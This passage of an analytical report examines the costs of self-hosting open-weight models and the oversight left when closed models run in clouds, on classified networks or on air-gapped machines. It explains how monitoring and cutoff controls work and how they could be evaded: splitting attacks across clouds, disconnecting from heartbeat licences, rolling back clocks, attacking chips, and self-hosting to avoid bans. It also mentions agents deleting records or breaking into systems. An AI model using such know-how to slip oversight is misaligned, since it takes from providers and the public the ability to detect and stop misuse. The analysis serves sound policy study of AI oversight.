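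Demand is less steady from one second to the next. Ayoub and colleagues found that sub-agents arrive in groups, with seven requests in the median group and 51 or more in the largest tenth of groups. A firm with one server must either keep capacity free for these bursts, which lowers u, or let its agents wait.

A large host has enough customers to smooth out such bursts, and it gains more from batching. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* compares B300s with a rack of 72 linked GPUs, at the same speed for each user. The B300s handled about 20 requests at once at $0.242 per million tokens, while the rack handled about 1,010 at $0.061. Both figures assume the costs of a very large owner. A small firm renting B300s at retail prices would pay about $0.46 per million tokens, nearly twice as much as the large owner pays on the same hardware.

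Lambda, a cloud company, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, the B300's predecessor, at 32 simultaneous requests. The server processed 6,320 tokens a second, or about 17 billion a month. Z.ai would charge about $33,000 for that many tokens without caching, so a firm that never sent more than 32 requests at a time might barely save enough to cover its costs, even if the server ran constantly.

If hosts are so much more efficient, self-hosting can save money only because hosts charge well above their costs. Z.ai's charge for repeated input makes up about two-thirds of its blended price of $0.37. DeepSeek charges $0.0028 per million tokens for repeated input to its V4 Flash model, about 1/93 of Z.ai's price. If Z.ai matched that, its blended price would fall to about $0.13 and the 13% threshold would rise to 37%. A host that wanted to keep its heaviest customers could therefore cut this one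 price and remove much of their reason to leave.

### What the memory shortage does to F

Memory has been scarce in 2026, and a model server needs a lot of it. The GPUs hold the model's weights and the working data for every open conversation. Servers for agents also keep an agent's working data in ordinary memory while the agent waits for a tool. In one test by Ayoub and colleagues, adding this ordinary memory storage nearly tripled output at 128 simultaneous requests, from 951 to 2,776 tokens a second. A firm that buys less memory may therefore lower F but lose more through a smaller q.

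The shortage had not raised the largest owners' estimated costs by July 2026. SemiAnalysis put their hourly cost that month at $2.26 for a B300 and $1.22 for an H200, down from $2.34 and $1.41 in the August 2025 figures in its *GLM 5.2 — B300 vs H200 Performance per Dollar*. Small buyers have less power to secure scarce parts, and some pay far more. Featherless AI's *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories* prices a B300 instance, apparently with four GPUs, at $23,360 a month, or $8 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 13% threshold rises to 21%. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the shortage, because rents also vary with contract length and the services included.

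Hosts have to buy memory too. If they pass on the cost, p rises along with F and the threshold may hardly move. The gain goes to firms that bought their servers before prices went up.

### What the cost studies assumed

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compares nine open-weight models with commercial APIs. The time a firm would take to recover its hardware costs ranges from 0.3 months, if a small model on a $2,000 graphics card replaces Claude 4 Opus, to 69 months, if Kimi K2 on sixteen data-centre GPUs replaces GPT-5.

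They assumed that the hardware runs 160 hours a month and produces only 800 tokens a second from the sixteen GPUs, and they counted electricity but not staff. These choices partly offset one another, since longer hours and better software would shorten the payback period and salaries would lengthen it. Their formula also bills two tokens of output for every token of input, which is a bigger problem for anyone running agents. Agent traffic is almost entirely input, which costs much less, so the savings they calculated do not apply to agents.

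*If I Buy GPUs to Self-Host GLM and DeepSeek* (2026) shows that whether self-hosting pays off depends heavily on what the server replaces. A server for GLM-5.2 costs about $400,000 to $500,000, and a workstation for DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $32,500.

| What the hardware replaces | GLM-5.2 server | DeepSeek V4 Flash workstation |
|---|---|---|
| API use without caching | 14 months | 21 months |
| API use by agents, 92% of input cached | 2.3–2.9 months | 10.5 months |
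| Flat monthly subscriptions | 22–27 years | Not calculated |

All of these payback periods are based on full load around the clock and exclude the costs of staff, network charges and spare machines. At 25% use, the GLM server would take about 10 to 12 months to pay for itself against the API, instead of two or three. The result for subscriptions is so different because 29 subscriptions, at $1,344 a year each, would cover everything the server could produce. A firm whose programmers can work on flat-rate plans has almost no financial reason to buy a server while providers keep offering those plans.

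Ayoub and colleagues have the best measurements for agents, because they used 64 GPUs to replay requests based on real traffic. They calculated a cost of $0.05 per million input tokens and $3.55 per million output tokens, both below Z.ai's prices. Most of them work for Red Hat, which sells software for running models this way, but they disclose that the figures include only GPU rent and assume the cluster stays at the measured load around the clock. At half that load, each token would cost twice as much.

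### What hardware a strong model needs

GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, or weights. At eight bits each, they take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory. Long conversations push the total past a terabyte, so firms usually run the model on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, which have 1,128 gigabytes in total. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its published weights take up 1.56 terabytes even when compressed, and eight B300s are about the smallest practical Nvidia set-up for running it.

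A firm can rent eight B300s for about $25,000 a month. Buying them for $450,000 and using them for four years would cost about $11,000 a month, including electricity, but the owner bears the risk that they become obsolete early. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives an extreme case. At a fairly high speed for each user, a current rack of linked GPUs ran K3 for $0.054 per million tokens, while H200s cost $4.85. A firm that had bought H200s for GLM would have been better off paying a host to run K3.

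Workstations can now run much better models than they could a year ago. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for each token, so it is fast for its size. Its weights take up about 160 gigabytes, so they fit on two 96-gigabyte graphics cards, which makes the $32,500 workstation possible.

In October 2026, V4 Flash's successor, V4.1 Flash, and GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models on a broad test of ability by Artificial Analysis (2026). If V4.1 Flash is about the same size as V4 Flash, a workstation could run one of those two models. That would be a big change from September, when Mozilla found that models small enough for a single GPU trailed far behind the leader.

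Both models were still well behind the best closed models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and Moonshot had not yet released its weights, so any model a firm could download was at least 12 points behind. The gap had been 3 points on the previous version of the index. Some of the increase may come from the new tests. Most of them keep their questions or answers private, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to them.

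A firm might still accept a 12-point gap for routine work. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes the software executive Dhruv Amin as saying that companies that use frontier models for everything are "chartering a jet to cross the street". However, Amin sells a tool for building apps, so he benefits from cheap models.

### Reasons other than price

Some of the usual arguments for self-hosting are arguments for open weights, which a hosting company can also run. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, says in SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) that customers want to adapt models to their own data, but they can do that on his servers. Likewise, a European firm that doesn't want its text to pass through China can rent GLM from an American or European host instead of using Z.ai's service.

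Self-hosting is more useful when a firm can't show its data to any supplier, or needs the model to work without an internet connection. But the firm then has to secure the server itself, and a provider with a large security team may well protect a small clinic's records better than the clinic can. In Mozilla's survey, 26% of developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, almost as many as named the cost of infrastructure.

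A firm with its own copy of the weights doesn't have to worry about losing access to the model, but its server can still break down. Renting a second server as a spare raises F to about $59,600 and the 13% threshold to 22%.

When Hugging Face investigated the July breach, its main reason for running a model on its own machines was to avoid refusals. Its security team first sent the attack logs to commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The logs contained working exploits and real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to reconstruct what the agents had done.

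By running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, the team kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials referred to in the logs inside the company. An outside host might have been willing to run the model on the same logs, but the team would have had to send it that data. Hugging Face now advises other security teams to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

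The break-even formula is of little use when investigating a breach. If a team needed 2 billion tokens for the investigation, Z.ai would charge about $740 at the agent rate. Renting eight B300s for a week would cost about $5,700, and they would sit idle almost 99% of the time. The company would still gladly pay the extra $5,000, provided it already knew how to set the model up. Hugging Face had the skills and the hardware, but a smaller victim may not.

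A provider could also make self-hosting less necessary by checking who is making a request. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the provider could have made a narrow exception if it had been able to verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems and that the company's security team was authorised to study them. OpenMined develops technology for this kind of verification, so it has an interest in the argument, but OpenAI's identity checks for security researchers rest on much the same idea, although they help only people who enrol in advance.

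### Who would self-host a harmful agent?

The calculation is different for an attacker. An attacker whom every reputable provider would ban has no hosted alternative at any price, so a server may be worth having even if it is busy only 1% of the time. If the attacker has broken into someone else's servers, F is close to zero. An ordinary firm might reject a $450,000 server because it would be idle too often, but a state intelligence agency could easily afford it. A criminal group could recover the cost from one large extortion payment, and could try the $32,500 workstation first.

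Hosting companies could therefore see most agents and still miss most of the harmful ones. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 agents are harmful, and 60% of the harmful agents run on private machines, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. Hosting companies can then see about 95% of all agents but only 4 of the 10 harmful ones. Nobody has measured the real shares.

The known cases suggest that attackers don't always choose privacy. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 presumably had the money to run its own model but used Claude anyway, and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen key. They may have wanted the most capable model, or the most convenient one. But these cases come from a provider's own monitoring, so they can't include any group that was already self-hosting. Every ban also gives attackers another reason to accept a weaker model that no provider can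 cut off.

A company that rents out hardware can still cut off an attacker, but no outside company can do so once the attacker owns the hardware. The workstation figures suggest that the hardware barrier Tse and colleagues describe is weakening for models just below the largest, though two graphics cards can run far fewer agents at once than a rack can.

Ordinary firms could also add to the risk without intending harm. Self-hosting saves the most money for firms that run many agents day and night, and those firms have the most chances for an agent to delete the wrong records or break into a system it was only supposed to test. A hosting company may watch for abuse and gives victims someone to contact. A bank that moves its agents onto its own servers can pay its security staff to monitor them and respond to victims, but a start-up that moves to save money may skip monitoring for the same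 reason.

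## What oversight remains when a closed model runs in a customer's own environment?

A firm can use a closed-weight model through a cloud company or have one installed on a machine in its own building. In either case, the model's developer often can't see what the firm's agents are doing, but someone outside the firm can usually still cut them off.

The table is ordered roughly from most developer control to least. It is based on the companies' own documents, except for Google's classified contract, which only press reports describe.

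| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Does the developer see traffic? | Who looks for abuse | Who can suspend use | Can the customer refuse updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's cloud, where Anthropic operates the model | Yes | Anthropic | Anthropic | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google's Agent Platform | Google | Yes, under Google's published terms | Google and Anthropic | Google; Anthropic through Google | No |
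| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No | Microsoft | Microsoft | No |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No | AWS | AWS; Anthropic through AWS | No |
| Bedrock in AWS's European Sovereign Cloud | AWS | No | AWS | AWS | No |
| OpenAI models on Pentagon classified networks | A cloud operator, not named | Yes, according to OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, by ending the contract | Not public |
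| Gemini on Pentagon classified networks | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | It can have safety settings changed |
| Gemini on the customer's premises, connected to Google | Customer's machine, in encrypted memory | Apparently not | The customer, if anyone | Google | Probably not |
| Gemini on the customer's premises, disconnected | Customer's site, where Google operates the system | Not remotely | The customer, if anyone | Google, through people on the site | Not under the contract |

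In the first five rows, the safeguards run on the cloud company's servers, so the customer has no update to install or refuse.

### Data boundaries in cloud marketplaces

A cloud company promises its customers a data boundary, meaning that their prompts stay within certain systems and only certain people may read them. Whether the model's developer is inside that boundary depends on who operates the model, which can vary within one cloud. On Foundry, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and promises that customers' prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. By contrast, Anthropic operates Claude there and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Text flagged by automatic safeguards can leave Microsoft's cloud for review by Anthropic's staff, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

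A firm that switches an agent from GPT to Claude on Foundry therefore changes who can monitor the agent, even though the firm still pays Microsoft. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, won't allow Claude on Foundry because of how the service handles data. In July, Foundry also had no European data zone for Claude.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon Bedrock now keeps customer data from Anthropic, even for customers that still have June's data-sharing setting turned on. AWS enforces its storage rules by comparing the customer's retention setting with the settings each model allows. If a bank forbids all storage, its programmers get an error when they call Fable 5.2, but they can still use Claude Opus 4.8, and AWS stores nothing.

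What Google's Agent Platform stores depends on the model. For most Gemini models, Google Cloud may store prompts that its software flags as suspicious, but customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. For Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it normally stores every prompt and answer for up to 30 days. A large bank's agent can therefore leave a complete record with Google if it runs on Fable and none if it does the same work on an ordinary Gemini model. Google's terms also require customers to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, though that requirement may be left over from June, since AWS has dropped its own version.

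Developers keep some influence over traffic they can't see. On Google's platform, OpenAI must approve a customer's request for zero data retention even though Google stores the logs, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. AWS and the developer decide such requests together. When the US government issued its export order in June, AWS cut off access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request.

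The cloud company handles most of the enforcement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email a customer it suspects of abuse to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer that breaks the rules or doesn't reply. This process may be slow, and an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone opened the email. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review, but its software can still check their traffic. If the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the account or ask the customer to accept human review again.

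An attacker can also split an attack between clouds so that no single company can examine all of it. Suppose an intruder uses Claude on Foundry to study a target and Claude on Bedrock to write the exploit. Anthropic can examine the first half and AWS the second. If the intruder had used Anthropic's own API for both, Anthropic might have been able to connect them.

### Government clouds and classified networks

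Some cloud companies run separate regions for public bodies or for customers in one jurisdiction. AWS publishes its abuse rules for Bedrock on the documentation site of its European Sovereign Cloud and warns that services there may differ. If the rules apply there unchanged, a European ministry using Fable would still have an outside company, AWS, checking its agents for abuse.

A classified network is harder for outsiders to monitor because it is separate from the public internet and only people with security clearances may use it. A developer can monitor its model there only if the government lets in the developer's software or cleared staff. OpenAI and Google agreed to different terms with the Pentagon on this in 2026.

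OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI won't put its models on "edge devices", such as a computer aboard a drone. It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

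This sounds close to the control OpenAI has over customers of its own API. But OpenAI has quoted only parts of the contract, and those parts do not include the terms on classifiers, cleared staff or cloud-only use. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's summary for those terms.

The contract wording that OpenAI did publish is weaker than its summary. OpenAI lists directing autonomous weapons among its "red lines", but the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon might therefore be able to loosen the limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. The contract does give a date for the main directive on autonomous weapons, but it also refers to "Department policy" in general,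 with no date.

OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the cloud-only rule excludes. The argument is convincing for a drone that must keep working after it loses its radio link, but a model in a data centre could choose targets for a weapon that stays connected. Preventing that would depend on the contract, the classifiers and the cleared staff.

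Classifiers may not help much against illegal surveillance. A request to match names against phone location records looks much the same whether the people are foreign soldiers or American protesters. Cleared staff might be able to tell the difference, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many there are or how much traffic they can read.

Google accepted less control in its April agreement. The agreement also allows all lawful use, but Google must adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes a clause under which Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Since both contracts allow all lawful use, they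 differ mainly in who controls the filters.

The Pentagon cares about those filters. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, citing records that The Intercept obtained by suing.

Even so, OpenAI appears to have kept control of its classifiers. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk partly because it feared that Anthropic would alter Claude, yet only days earlier it had accepted a deal that lets OpenAI keep updating its safeguards. A provider can evidently keep this control even when its customer is very powerful, but may find it hard to use. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.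 If OpenAI ended its contract, the Pentagon could turn to Google, on terms that give the Pentagon more control.

### Putting the weights on the customer's machine

A provider that puts closed weights on a customer's machine risks having someone copy them. Confidential computing, which OpenAI is developing to hide customers' text from its own staff, can also hide a provider's weights from the customer. In outline, it can work like this:

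1. The provider encrypts the weights, delivers them to the customer's machine and keeps the key.
2. The machine starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside the computer with encrypted memory.
3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a secret built into the chip.
4. The provider checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
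5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

If the customer changes the software, for instance to save the weights to an ordinary disk, the fingerprint changes and the provider withholds the key. The GPUs need similar protection because they hold the weights while the model runs. Google Cloud already rents machines whose signed statements cover both the processor and the GPU.

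Google offers a version of Gemini that runs in confidential virtual machines on the customer's premises but stays connected to Google. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*, these virtual machines protect both the model's weights and the customer's prompts. The customer buys a server with eight H200 GPUs that meets Google's exact specification, and a Google technician installs the software on site. The server exchanges a regular signal, or heartbeat, with Google. Google Cloud says that if the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns.

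The heartbeat works much like a licence that expires every half hour. If a customer disconnected from the internet to escape Google's control, an agent taking a step every ten seconds could take about 180 more steps before the model stopped. This is a much stronger control than the licence key Shevlane imagined, although Google presents the heartbeat as a check on the software, not as a way to punish misuse. But an hour-long internet outage also stops an honest customer's agents.

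A provider could issue a longer licence to a machine that has to work offline. If the provider issued a new 90-day licence every 90 days and decided on a random day to stop, the customer would have an average of 45 days left. The customer might also try to set the machine's clock back, so the licence would need a clock that the customer can't change. The customer would also have months alone with the hardware, and a successful physical attack on the chip could reveal the weights or let the customer forge the signed statement.

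Confidential computing doesn't show anyone what an agent is doing. The fingerprint identifies the program, which is the same whether an agent is sorting invoices or planning a break-in. The encryption that protects the weights also hides the prompts from outsiders, and the harness and its tools can run elsewhere on the customer's network. A provider could include a classifier in the approved software and use the fingerprint to confirm that it was running. The classifier could block dangerous requests without revealing them. Telling the provider about them would require sending information out, and many of these customers bought a private machine so that nothing would leave it.

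The connected version currently offers only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that firms usually run on the same number and type of GPUs, is almost certainly more capable. A customer that wants a strong private agent may therefore choose GLM-5.2, for which no provider can require a heartbeat signal.

### Machines with no connection at all

Google also sells an air-gapped version, with no link to the internet or to Google. It became generally available with Gemini in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Someone has to carry the software in on a portable storage device, such as an external hard drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed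 Cloud air-gapped*.

Without a connection, Google can't use a heartbeat, so it relies on a contract and on people at the site. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* make its generative models available only in systems that Google operates and prohibit customers from downloading any part of the models. Customers that run other Google software themselves must install each new release within 30 days of notice. Google's operators would presumably install updates to the generative models, although the customer controls who enters the building.

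The terms include rules for protecting the weights. The customer must limit who can reach the models, keep access logs, lock the rooms, escort visitors and report any breach. When the contract ends, it must delete the models. A customer could follow all of these rules without ever reading a transcript of what its agents did.

Google's terms let it suspend a customer immediately if it suspects that the customer is copying its models or building a competing service. The terms also ban harmful uses but describe no system for detecting them, and a disconnected machine can't send Google a warning. Google would have to learn of a problem from the customer or from its own operators, and someone would then have to switch the model off on site.

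### How common are these arrangements?

Customers often buy closed-weight models through cloud companies, whose marketplaces brought in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Disconnected models are probably rare, though no public count seems to exist. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first closed frontier model that firms could run on their premises, and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models. Cirrascale now offers Gemini on private hardware, either connected or air-gapped.

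A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose customers have 1,000 disconnected servers with eight H200s each, which is a guess. At the speed that Ayoub and colleagues measured for GLM-5.2, each could process about 144 billion tokens a month if it never stopped:

- 1,000 servers at 10% of capacity: 14.4 trillion tokens a month
- Together AI and Fireworks, two large hosts of open-weight models: about 1,600 trillion

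The disconnected servers would process less than 1% as many tokens as those two companies, or about 9% as many at full capacity. Gemini may run faster or slower than GLM, but disconnected closed models would need many more than 1,000 servers to make up a large share of AI use. Token counts are a poor measure of the stakes, however, since a military network might use few tokens for very serious decisions.

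Figures for Google's sales of air-gapped systems and for AI use on classified networks would allow a much better estimate, but governments have good reason to keep the figures on classified use secret. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). It would also help to know how many cloud customers have exemptions from logging or human review, since these exemptions probably affect far more agents than air-gapped machines do.

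### Who watches instead, and do they have reason to?

When a closed model runs in the cloud, the cloud company now does most of the oversight instead of the developer. On a disconnected machine, the customer is responsible for oversight, and the only outsiders who might notice what the agent does are Google's operators.

Cloud companies have large security teams with the skill to monitor agents, and a firm may keep its harness and databases on the same cloud as the model. In principle, the cloud company could then see that an agent had deleted ten million records, while the model's developer would see only a call to "nightly cleanup". But AWS promises that its staff can't normally look at customers' data in Bedrock, so it has given up much of this advantage to win customers. It also knows less than Anthropic about how people get around Claude's safeguards.

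Cloud companies have mixed incentives to monitor their customers. They don't want criminals on their servers, and developers can make monitoring a condition of letting them sell their models. But a large bank may spend far more on storage and databases than on AI, so suspending its whole account would put all of that revenue at risk. Exemptions such as Google's for customers with master agreements suggest that concern for this revenue already affects who gets monitored.

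Customers who run a model on their own machines, like those who keep their own logs, have less reason to look for harm to outsiders than for damage to their own systems, especially if nobody else could discover that harm.

The Pentagon has the skill and the motive to catch an agent that disobeys orders. But if officials order an agent to spy on Americans illegally, the agent is doing what its customer asked, and the people monitoring it may work for the officials who gave the order. Courts and Congress could investigate later, if they heard about it. On a classified network, OpenAI's cleared staff might be the only outsiders who could notice the spying as it happened.
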